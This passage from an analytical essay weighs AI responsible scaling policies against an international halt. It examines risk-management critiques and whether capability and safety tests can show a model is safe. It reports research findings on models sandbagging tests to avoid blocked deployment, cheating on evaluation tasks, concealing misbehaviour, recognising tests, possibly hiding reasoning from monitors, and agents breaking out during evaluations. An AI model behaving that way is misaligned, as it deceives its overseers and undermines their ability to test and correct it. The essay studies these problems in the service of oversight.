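Even if every company stops at a capability threshold, the problem may already be harder to manage, because a threshold usually applies to a model that already exists in some form. If a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before that point because controls on use would be more invasive. They also argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear,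 so a limit should leave plenty of room for error.

A law could fix much of this. If every country adopted the impossible threshold, and the law also covered chips and research on better methods, the result would look much like MIRI's proposed halt, except for when it starts. Hubinger always intended government action to follow company policies, though he did not propose controls this broad. His answer is therefore reasonable as a description of where regulation might end up, but much less convincing for a voluntary policy.

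Even a worldwide rule might not last if it turned out that nobody could meet its condition. Many members of Karnofsky's coalition would have agreed to the rule because they expected safeguards to be ready, or the danger never to arrive. Once they learned that the pause might last decades, they would have a strong reason to ask for an easier condition. A halt has this problem too, but its supporters know from the start that they are agreeing to a long stop.

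The other half of the argument is that a company which resumes does so too soon. This does not require dishonesty, since if no reliable test exists, a company under pressure may persuade itself that its safeguards are adequate. One critic in the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right* was especially worried about policies that looked adequate to governments but were not, and thought these much worse than clearly inadequate ones. Hubinger shared the worry and said it was one reason to campaign for better policies.

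A company can also change the condition before it has to pause. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and adopted what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described as more flexible responses. A pessimist has the same objection to this as to resuming too soon, which is that development continues without the safeguards that were supposed to come first.

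### What MIRI would stop

Scher and colleagues make a detailed proposal for an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, and the coalition would try to bring in every other country. They admit that the political will for this does not exist, and suggest building up to the agreement in stages.

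The agreement would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP:

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the agreement would ban new training runs.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, developers would need approval, and officials would monitor the run.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers could train without approval or monitoring.

These limits are strict enough to ban new training runs on the scale of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. People could still use existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

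A limit on computing power would not be enough by itself. At the threefold annual rate of improvement, developers could match a model like R1 within the 10<sup>24</sup> limit after about fifteen months. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The agreement would therefore ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limits effective. If methods kept improving, ordinary home computers might eventually be powerful enough for dangerous AI, and they think monitoring those computers would be wrong even if it were possible.

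To check compliance, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by tracing supply chains, monitoring power use, inspecting sites and listening to whistleblowers. The coalition would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inside the facilities, inspectors would check whether the owners were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, though devices built into the chips might later do some of the checking.

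Research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned work, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because a new method would suggest that someone had done secret research. The coalition would start with export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join or broke the rules, and could go on to disrupt their projects by other means.

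MIRI had changed its position on chips since 2023, when Soares wanted governments to stop the development of better ones. The agreement would let factories keep making chips as long as the coalition could track them. Scher and colleagues chose this more permissive rule to preserve the safe uses of AI, though they are not certain that they struck the right balance. They accept that it shortens the warning time, because a country that abandoned the agreement would already have the hardware for a large training run. If the coalition had dismantled the chips and the industry behind them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

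Their choice leaves some of the problem that worried Karnofsky and Christiano about partial pauses. If the agreement collapsed after ten years, developers could restart with ten more years of chips. In 2023, a commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* had suggested a different order, stopping hardware progress first, then better algorithms, then scaling, and holding the pause for perhaps twenty years. The commenter thought good scaling policies were worse than this but considerably better than a weak pause.

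Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks of the agreement: the loss of useful AI, the end of the American lead, damage to industry and financial markets, and the risk that inspections would leak secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers and concentrate chips. Scher and colleagues think this danger is smaller than the danger of letting a handful of people control a superintelligence. A person who doubts that anyone will build one soon has much less reason to accept the surveillance.

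A halt also needs conditions for ending it. Scher and colleagues do not settle on a final set, but they suggest several possibilities: a record of alignment researchers solving problems over many years, an established consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work, strong government controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. Like the conditions that Hubinger's critics proposed in 2023, these rely on expert judgement.

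The pessimists' criticism also applies to a halt. If good results on weaker systems reveal little about a superintelligence, even a long record of success might not justify building one. And if officials cannot judge progress in alignment, as Soares thought, they cannot easily judge when to lift a halt. For anyone who thinks the risk is high, the advantage of a halt is that mistakes are more likely to prolong it than to end in catastrophe. But this is also a reason to expect a halt to last much longer than necessary if the pessimists are wrong.

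The pessimists are still interested in evidence. In a 2026 discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter reported that Yudkowsky was sceptical of the accuracy of Anthropic's recent safety research but still wanted people to look hard for early signs of danger. This account is second-hand, but it fits what Soares wrote about tests in 2023.

### The objection from risk management

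The case against scaling policies does not depend on extinction being nearly certain. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify their agreement. In the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*, a defender of the six-month pause thought the next generation of models was unlikely to threaten humanity, but he did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1 per cent for each tenfold increase in computing power. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths.

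Simeon Campos turned this kind of reasoning into a detailed criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), arguing that companies had ignored what other dangerous industries already knew. He had spent several months studying their safety standards, especially those for nuclear power, and about ten months helping to write standards for AI.

In ordinary risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable, in both likelihood and severity. It then searches for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each possibility is, and reduces the risks until they fall within the limit. After that it monitors them and reports to the people exposed. Campos thought capability evaluations belonged in the monitoring stage, but the companies were using them as a substitute for the earlier stages.

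The lack of a stated limit on risk makes it hard to say what a capability threshold is for. METR's bioweapons example concerned a model that could make most people with a life sciences degree about as effective at developing a bioweapon as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model could do this for only 10 per cent of them. Without a limit, such as a 0.1 per cent chance of killing more than 1 per cent of humanity, a company can measure the model's ability precisely and still not know whether the resulting risk is tolerable.

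Campos found the same problem in Anthropic's statement that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world. He pointed out that this could mean a chance of one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand. He doubted that Anthropic could demonstrate the lowest figure, and he considered the other two alarming. A vague word also protects the company if the unlikely event happens, because outsiders cannot tell whether the company managed the risk badly or was just unlucky.

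Nuclear regulators set much more exact risk limits. According to figures Campos cites, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage rate of no more than once in 10,000 years. US utilities ask for once in 100,000 years. The best operating plants achieve about once in a million years, and the next generation should come close to once in ten million.

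Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, given how poorly people could measure capabilities at the time. Several answers were above 1 per cent, and the highest was 5 per cent. Even 1 per cent a year is a hundred times the regulator's limit for core damage, a far smaller harm than extinction. But nuclear engineers calculate their figures from models of plants they understand well, while Campos collected informal guesses from people he knew. His figures are better evidence that nobody had done a proper assessment than of what such an assessment would find.

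One might object that nobody can estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Campos replied that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had few accidents to learn from, and that they improved by making estimates anyway. Methods for combining expert forecasts already existed and could be applied to AI. This is a fair reply, but engineers can measure the failure rates of a reactor's pumps and valves separately, and a neural network has no obvious equivalent parts. Campos thought that engineers could vouch for reactors mainly because they understood them. In his view, a developer that cannot show its risks are acceptable has failed, whatever the reason. If regulators applied that standard strictly to systems that nobody understands, they might end up close to Soares's halt without assuming that doom was likely.

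Campos worried as much about how the companies searched for risks as about how they estimated them. Nuclear accidents have often surprised the people in charge, including the engineers at Chernobyl, who had not thought such an accident was possible. The scaling policies listed a few dangerous abilities but had no systematic process for finding others, and did not seem to cover the ways in which several abilities might combine. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* similarly argued that a company should need strong evidence against dangers nobody had thought of, as well as tests for the known ones. Hubinger agreed, and said that a company that really understood its model would notice problems its other tests had missed. This was why he wanted a test of understanding, though no such test exists.

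Campos also criticized the escape clause in METR's template, which he called the "white knight clause", because he thought every company would see itself as the good one. He expected OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to say they had to stay at the frontier to solve alignment, and Meta and Mistral to say they were preventing a concentration of power. METR's requirement to tell the authorities did not reassure him much, because he thought a government that had left a company to act as the white knight was unlikely to be paying attention.

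He did not want to throw everything away. Campos praised METR's work on safety margins and on how particular dangers might arise, and thought that Anthropic had developed many useful safeguards. He would have put these inside an existing framework, such as the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risk, although he admitted that experts from other industries considered such standards extremely weak. He also suggested repairs for companies that kept their scaling policies:

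- They should call the policies voluntary safety commitments, and state that these are not a sufficient basis for regulation.
- They should publish a separate account of the measures that would be sufficient, and promise to adopt them if all other large developers did so under reliable enforcement.
- An independent body should choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts to estimate the dangers of an ASL-3 system, with a public method.

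The panel would estimate the yearly chance that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran steals the model, and the chance that someone then uses the stolen copy for bioweapons or large cyberattacks. It would also estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident before the ASL-4 tests give a warning. Companies could keep answers private if publishing them would help attackers. The idea resembles Soares's proposal for independent actuaries, and people who disagree about alignment could all support it.

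In 2026 Anthropic adopted something like the separation Campos wanted between what a company does alone and what would be enough. As Williams and Freund describe, version 3.0 of its policy turned some safeguards, including a demanding security standard from the research organisation RAND, into recommendations for the whole industry. These recommendations are weaker than what Campos had proposed, which was a firm promise to adopt such measures once others did.

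Hubinger found Campos's criticism "very frustrating". In his reply to *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, he agreed that the existing policies were insufficient and said nobody was really arguing about that. He considered it more important whether the policies would make better regulation easier to pass, and he thought they would. He expected governments to have many more chances to strengthen the rules as AI became more important to the economy. Campos had said there was too little time for this, and had asked for an example of any industry whose voluntary standards had improved substantially within five years.

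In his reply, Hubinger defends the policies as a starting point, but he does not explain why they should leave out an acceptable level of risk. A company could state that level on the first day, even if it could not yet prove that it met it. Christiano's estimate of the probability that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would give a warning in time came closer to what Campos wanted. But this was Christiano's own judgement of a single threshold, and Anthropic had not committed itself to any such figure.

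Some later frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found. Even a numerical threshold does not always limit risk. The autonomous replication threshold in Anthropic's first policy specified how capable a model could become before Anthropic had to respond, but not how large a chance of catastrophe the company would accept.

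## Whether tests can show that a model is safe enough to continue

A conditional pause relies on tests to decide when a developer must stop and when it may resume. A test can give direct evidence of danger, because a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do it. Evidence of safety is harder to get, because a model that fails the task may be unable to do it or may have failed for some other reason. A developer that continues after such a result is assuming that the model is unable, and may be wrong.

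### What each kind of test takes for granted

Hubinger trusted capability evaluations, which test what a model could do if it tried, much more than safety evaluations, which test what it would try to do. He had explained why earlier in 2023, in *When can we trust model evaluations?* There he asked what would have to be true for each kind of test to work even if the model wanted to mislead its testers.

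| Test | What the testers do | What has to be true | What the result can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Give the model questions or tasks as it stands | The model is not tailoring its answers to the test | Ability or intentions, but neither reliably in advanced models |
| Test after training by reward | Reward the model for succeeding at the task, then measure how often it succeeds | The model does not avoid success during the training | Ability |
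| Test after training on examples | Train the model on worked examples like those in the test | The model cannot interfere with its own training | Ability |
| Test of understanding | Study the model's internal workings | Hubinger put only question marks | Intentions |

Extra training helps against a model that fails on purpose, because each deliberate failure counts as an error and the training should gradually remove the habit. Training by reward doesn't work if the model never succeeds, because the testers then have nothing to reward. Training on worked examples avoids this problem, but people have to be able to write the examples.

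To defeat training on examples, a model would have to predict how the training would change it and arrange its thinking to prevent the change. Hubinger thought this was so difficult that testers could probably trust tests that use such training until models were well beyond human ability. He made an exception for models that could record commitments in a database or edit their own weights.

This method cannot measure intentions. If testers train a model to set up copies of itself on rented computers, they learn whether it can do so, but not whether it would have done so without that training. To find that out, they have to observe the model without such training, and a model could behave well just to appear harmless.

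Hubinger also sketched a rule for developers to apply before training each new model. If capability tests cannot rule out that the next model could cause a catastrophe, the developer should not train a larger model without convincing evidence that the model would not try to cause one. The rule therefore requires a halt if capability tests can no longer rule out a catastrophe before anyone can supply that evidence.

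In 2023 he thought most models were too weak for this to matter yet. METR (2026) still concentrated on capabilities when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because it thought current models' limited ability was a more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control than their alignment. It expected alignment to matter more as capabilities improved. Companies that continue on this basis need to measure capabilities well.

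### Abilities that testers fail to find

Barnett and Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests can establish the least a model can do but not the most. They give an example from computer security. In one set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of a common type. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

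If a policy had set its threshold at finding half the flaws, GPT-4 Turbo would have scored far below it on the first test and well above it on the second, even though no one had trained a new model in between. A model can therefore cross a threshold after its developer has decided to continue, because elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, has improved.

This example is limited evidence against Hubinger, because he was defending tests that involved extra training and careful engineering, and the first team's test was much simpler. But extra training can also fail to reveal what a model can do. The main worry in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is "more boring failures" rather than a model that sabotages its training. A model might do a task best in some way that no human would, so training it to copy human examples would not bring out its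 full ability. It might also need more examples than the testers have.

Barnett and Thiergart make a similar point about superhuman abilities. Testers can train a model on known security flaws, but they have no examples of a new type of flaw that the model might be able to discover. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a model can learn while it works, so one that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills along the way.

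Defenders can answer part of this objection because, for misuse, testers need to find only the abilities that an attacker could find. Testers have important advantages over most attackers, since they can use versions of the model without safety training and can train it further, while the public can use only the finished product. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing for misuse could work in principle with enough effort, but they thought the tests available when they wrote were very likely to miss important dangers.

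The testers keep these advantages only while the weights stay secret. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, attackers can do the same extra training. A state willing to spend heavily may also outperform the testers, who cannot easily find out how capable such a state is because that information is classified. Any conclusion that a model is safe from misuse therefore relies on the developer's security as well as its tests.

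This answer does not work for a model that acts against its developers. Such a model would use even the abilities that testers had missed, so the testers would need to find close to the full extent of its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart say that there is no principled way to tell how close they are. The claim that developers can run capability evaluations reliably is therefore stronger for theft and misuse than for a model acting against its developers, which is the danger that worries pessimists most.

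One reply, from *The no sandbagging on checkable tasks hypothesis*, is that developers can usually get a model to do a task it is capable of, even if the model is working against them, as long as they can tell whether it has succeeded. Testers can usually check whether a model has broken into a computer or copied itself to another machine. If this is right, a model is much less likely to be hiding such abilities, but the hypothesis allows for exceptions, and testers would have to identify these in advance.

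Barnett and Thiergart turned their doubts into a proposed rule in *Declare and Justify* (2024). A developer that relies on tests would have to publish the assumptions behind them and defend each one to outside experts. For an existing model there are at least three:

- The testers have considered every way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the practice task would also fail the real one.
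- The testers have drawn out the model's abilities well enough.

Development would stop if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the developer could not justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, experts would have to judge that the assumptions held "with very high probability". Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse, but they do not know how anyone could justify them for a model acting by itself.

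This is a conditional rule, but for the most dangerous systems it works like a halt, because doubts about the test count against the developer. Hubinger might not object to that for models capable of taking over, since his own plan would stop developers until they could pass a test that does not yet exist. He and the pessimists disagree more about when the rule should start to apply. To settle this, they would need to know how capable the models are, which the tests are supposed to measure.

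### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a capability result can depend on a scoring decision. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It found more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids as cheating.

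| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. Suppose a policy required new safeguards at fifty hours. Sol's estimate would be below that threshold under METR's usual method, as would the top of the interval, but above it under either of the other methods. If the policy didn't specify a scoring method, the company would have to decide which result counted.

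None of the three ways of scoring cheating is obviously right. Counting it as failure may underestimate a model that could have done the work honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours was well beyond the range in which it trusted its tasks.

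Testers could reduce the problem by writing more long tasks. But a 70-hour task is nearly two weeks' work for one skilled person, so building a large collection and timing people on each task takes a lot of time and money. Testers could also fix bugs and make the rules clearer. METR thought that the wording of its instructions might affect how often a model cheats.

Even so, METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research and development, or that it met the highest threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. METR based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested to METR that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

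Using other evidence when one test fails is a reasonable way to judge one model, and a defender could say that testing should work this way because no single number decides the matter. But METR had to get part of its evidence from the company it was evaluating, and it inferred the rest from earlier models. Inferring from a trend is least useful for a model that breaks the trend, which is when a threshold matters most.

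### Models that recognise a test

A test of intentions is informative only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make it behave differently during the test. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without behaving differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* distinguishes these two possibilities, and researchers have separate evidence on each.

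Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, examined whether twelve models could tell tests from real use. They showed the models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether the user seemed to have a real need or to be measuring performance, and chose the questions that worked best for that model.

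Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.4, which is older than the Sol model that METR tested.

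These scores measure what a model can do when someone asks it directly, so they do not show how often models think about the question unprompted. Li and colleagues also assume the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. They found that the choice of records and questions could affect the scores more than the differences between models did, so small gaps in the ranking mean little. All twelve models still did much better than chance.

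Models' ability to recognize tests does not seem to come from one company's methods. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked inside six openly available models from four families and found signals of evaluation awareness in all of them. It also examined each stage of training for one family, Olmo. The signal was present before the model was trained to act as an assistant, grew stronger when developers trained it on example answers, and then stayed about the same.

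Models have also begun to mention tests in their written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to study part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. During that part, the share of cases in which o3's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this happened while OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, before any safety training and without training on alignment tests. They also report that such reasoning has increased in more recent training runs.

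The same study partly supports Hubinger. Throughout that training, o3 never mentioned on capability tests that it might be in an alignment test. But it reasoned more on both kinds of test about how it might be graded or monitored. Over the same period, its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated with little overall change, so reasoning more about grading and monitoring did not by itself make the model look safer.

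Other experiments suggest that awareness of being tested does affect behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that a model acted covertly against its instructions more often when researchers removed the passages of its reasoning in which it recognised a test, and less often when they added such passages. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, also cited an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which weakening some of the model's internal signals for fake or suspicious material made it mention tests less and misbehave more.

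These results imply that some safety tests make models look safer than they are. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites earlier studies that also found that models that mention a test tend to refuse more requests and get inflated safety scores. Nobody knows how large the error is. Hobbhahn asked how far testers can trust the other 80 per cent of cases if a model mentions the test in 20 per cent. The model may have noticed the test in those other cases without mentioning it.

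One experiment with o3 closely resembles the situation that a capability threshold creates. The testers gave o3 questions and let it learn that a high score would stop OpenAI from deploying it. At the end of its capability training, o3 took misaligned actions, such as doing badly on purpose, in 1.7 per cent of cases. The version that OpenAI released did so in 10.8 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think that o3 acted at least partly because of the consequences for its deployment. During the capability training, o3's awareness of the test rose significantly only when a high score would block its deployment, and not when a low score would.

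The scenario was artificial, and o3 behaved as intended in most cases. Hubinger recommends training a model on the questions first to guard against deliberate failure, and the testers did not do this. The result is a reason to insist on his more demanding tests and to distrust a policy that lets a company rely on ordinary ones.

Extra training does not solve the problem for safety evaluations in the same way. In another scenario, testers checked whether o3 would falsify records to avoid a penalty. It took misaligned actions in 95.2 per cent of cases at the end of its capability training, but in only 0.7 per cent when OpenAI released it. The share of cases in which it reasoned about graders and monitoring also fell, from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to do the right thing for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write such reasoning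 down. They were still working on a way to tell which. A company that wanted to end a pause would probably cite a fall like this as evidence of safety, even though its own researchers might not know what it meant.

METR faced a similar difficulty with Sol, which sometimes cheated or concealed misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. A rule that lets a company resume after good results on such tests would also let it resume if its model had learned to hide misbehaviour.

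Testers can make tests more realistic, or report how easily models recognise each test alongside its results, as Li and colleagues recommend. They can also intervene inside a model to make it less aware that it is being tested, as Anthropic did, and see whether it then behaves worse. This can uncover problems that ordinary tests miss. But Hobbhahn feared that any method of reducing this awareness might only hide it.

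### Dangers that nobody tested for

Testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. AI systems learn from different material than people do, and more of it, so they may have unfamiliar combinations of abilities. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice a biological threat that human experts had missed, in which case no one would have written a test for it.

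A related mistake is to test for a danger with the wrong task. Testers rarely let a model carry out a real attack, so they use simpler tasks instead. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, failure at a simpler task is reassuring only if the model must be able to do that task to do the dangerous thing. Anthropic's first policy measured the ability to survive independently partly by asking a model to write a worm. If a model could survive without a worm, its failure at that task would be little evidence that it was safe.

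Companies can at least have people look for gaps in their tests. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger said that part of his team's job at Anthropic was to check whether the company's evaluations covered all the ways a model might do harm, and whether its safeguards were sufficient. The team sent a report to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust before Anthropic released Claude 3. Such a review should catch some omissions, but the reviewers can miss the same things as the people who wrote the tests.

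If dangerous abilities rise together, as Hubinger expected, a model with an unexpected ability should also do well on the tests that companies already have. But a model might have such an ability and still do poorly on the tests if companies suppress whatever the tests measure, as one of his readers warned.

Suppose that models good at biology are usually also good at hacking and persuasion, and that a policy tests only biology. A company near the threshold could remove dangerous biology from its training data. The model's score would fall, and so would the risk that it helps someone make a pathogen. But the model could keep getting better at hacking and persuasion, and the biology test would no longer give warning of this.

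The company could do this without meaning to deceive anyone, since removing dangerous knowledge is a sensible safeguard. The reader expected that even if the company tried to suppress dangerous abilities more broadly, it would check its success mainly on those in the policy, and so would suppress those best. Testing each serious danger directly, including those that officials find less alarming, would cover the known dangers, but it gives up the shortcut that was supposed to reveal the unknown ones.

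If the company has only hidden an ability, testers may be able to bring it back. In one series of experiments, researchers reversed the leading methods for removing harmful abilities within 16 steps of further training. This supports Hubinger's case for training a model further before testing it. A thief with the weights could do the same, so a company should count a low score as a safeguard only if the score stays low after such training.

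### Auditors, margins and tests of understanding

Outside auditors are the most practical improvement. A company has a commercial reason to read an unclear result in its own favour, and an outsider can check its methods as well as its conclusions. Barnett and Thiergart want auditors to have the same access to the model as the developer, including the ability to use versions without safety training and to train the model further. The auditors would test the model before the company did, then review the company's work and follow up on anything doubtful.

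For METR's evaluation of Sol, OpenAI provided a version of the model without the usual restrictions, access to the model's full written reasoning, and information about incidents inside the company. But METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions, but warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

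*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) sets out a regulatory framework that would call for independent assessment where the consequences are severe, the assumptions are disputed or an institution's incentives threaten a credible review. All three conditions apply to tests for catastrophic risk. Under the framework, people can also be justified in acting before ruling out every other explanation. A regulator could therefore respond to the higher estimates of Sol's time horizon without first proving which estimate is correct.

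A safety margin makes a policy take effect before the tests show real danger. Barnett and Thiergart recommend stopping points much more cautious than a developer would need if its tests were reliable. A wide enough margin can make up for a test that regularly finds only part of a model's ability, but someone has to estimate how much the test misses. GPT-4 Turbo's first result turned out to be too low by a factor of twenty, which no one could have known from that result alone. A margin also doesn't protect against a danger that the testers never considered, or against a model that passes a safety test by recognising that it is a test.

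Auditors and margins therefore improve capability evaluations much more than safety evaluations. For safety evaluations, defenders mostly rely on Hubinger's proposed test of understanding, which would not require trusting the model's behaviour. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* he called measuring understanding a critical open problem.

Researchers can now find some signals of evaluation awareness inside models, and can change a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those signals. This is useful evidence about one trait, but it falls far short of showing that a model has no hidden aims. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that if developers train a model against the tools that detect unwanted reasoning, the model may get better at avoiding detection. Developers would then have to keep some of those tools out of training to have any chance of trusting them as a final check.

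Even without a final check, a pessimist can support a test that stops a company if it fails, without accepting that passing entitles the company to continue. Soares supported testing on these terms and called evaluations "at least harmless" in his 2023 review for MIRI.

Testing can be risky, as it was in 2026 when AI agents broke out during evaluations. It can also do harm if officials treat a pass as proof of safety. Barnett and Thiergart feared this false confidence, though they wanted testing to continue. In their view, a test can show the latest point at which a developer must act, but waiting that long may be dangerous.

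## Whether capability thresholds trigger too late

Even an accurate capability test can come too late. A model may already be dangerous while its developer is training it or using it internally, before anyone has tested it. Its ability may jump between tests. Or the test may come on time, but the developer may need longer to build the safeguards than models take to reach the next threshold.

Scaling policies deal with these delays by testing at regular intervals and setting the threshold below the level of capability that would be dangerous. The margin has to cover whatever a model can gain between two tests. Unless the developer is willing to pause, it also has to cover what the model can gain while any missing safeguards are built.

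### How Anthropic's intervals and margins changed

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy required tests at least every three months and a sixfold margin in effective compute.

A year later Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to this. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and thought the extra time had made them better. More seriously, it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. It could not predict such a margin with confidence using its existing techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this posed little risk as long as ability rose fairly smoothly with scale, but that it might need numerical predictions later.

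Version 2.0 of the policy replaced the fixed margin with informal forecasts. By the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the schedule was mainly for publishing risk reports.

| Version | When Anthropic was to assess its models | How it allowed for further growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Every three months, and after every fourfold rise in effective compute | A margin of six times as much effective compute |
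| 2.0 (October 2024) | In full after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in elicitation | Informal forecasts of how the model would do by the next full assessment |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | In a Risk Report every three to six months, with separate analyses of some models that are much more capable or risky | Anthropic's judgement of the remaining risk and its plans for monitoring it |

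Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that its staff would not rush to draw out a model's abilities. A longer interval gives a model more time to improve unobserved, but a rushed test may miss an ability. Under version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and decide within about a month. If a model fell just short of a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

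Version 2.0 also required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If the company could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This rule partly serves as a safety margin, because doubt can trigger safeguards before anyone has demonstrated a danger.

A margin measured in computing power gives less warning as progress speeds up. Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with a year in which computing power and training methods each improve threefold, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, the sixfold margin from the first policy would last a little under ten months. If a fourfold rise went unnoticed between two tests, the developer would have about two months left.

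If AI doubled the rate of progress, effective compute would instead grow 81-fold in a year, and the same sixfold margin would last less than five months. Under version 3.4, such a doubling is one of two ways a model can cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if it either observes or expects the doubling. If it waits to observe one, it will already have only half as much time to respond when it learns that the threshold has been crossed.

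### Danger before a test or between tests

A company can use a model for months before releasing it, so a threshold that only controls public release would come too late for some dangers. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy covered internal use by applying its deployment rules to employees as well as customers. Also, if a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet ready, and no temporary measure would do, Anthropic would delete the weights and pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

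These rules dealt mainly with theft and misuse. Once Anthropic had ASL-3 security, it could continue training even if it had not met the deployment standard. The company expected to refine the policy later to address other risks, such as an AI system that tries to subvert its operators' goals. Better security against theft does not remove that risk, because the model is already inside the company's systems.

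By 2026 Anthropic had a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets. It expected this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. Yet Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of such a model only after determining that it poses significantly greater risks than the models already covered. It then has 30 days to publish, and employees may have been using the model for weeks before the determination. Anthropic must also use each Risk Report to review any decisions since the previous one to deploy such models internally. This might improve later decisions, but it would come too late to prevent harm from the models under review.

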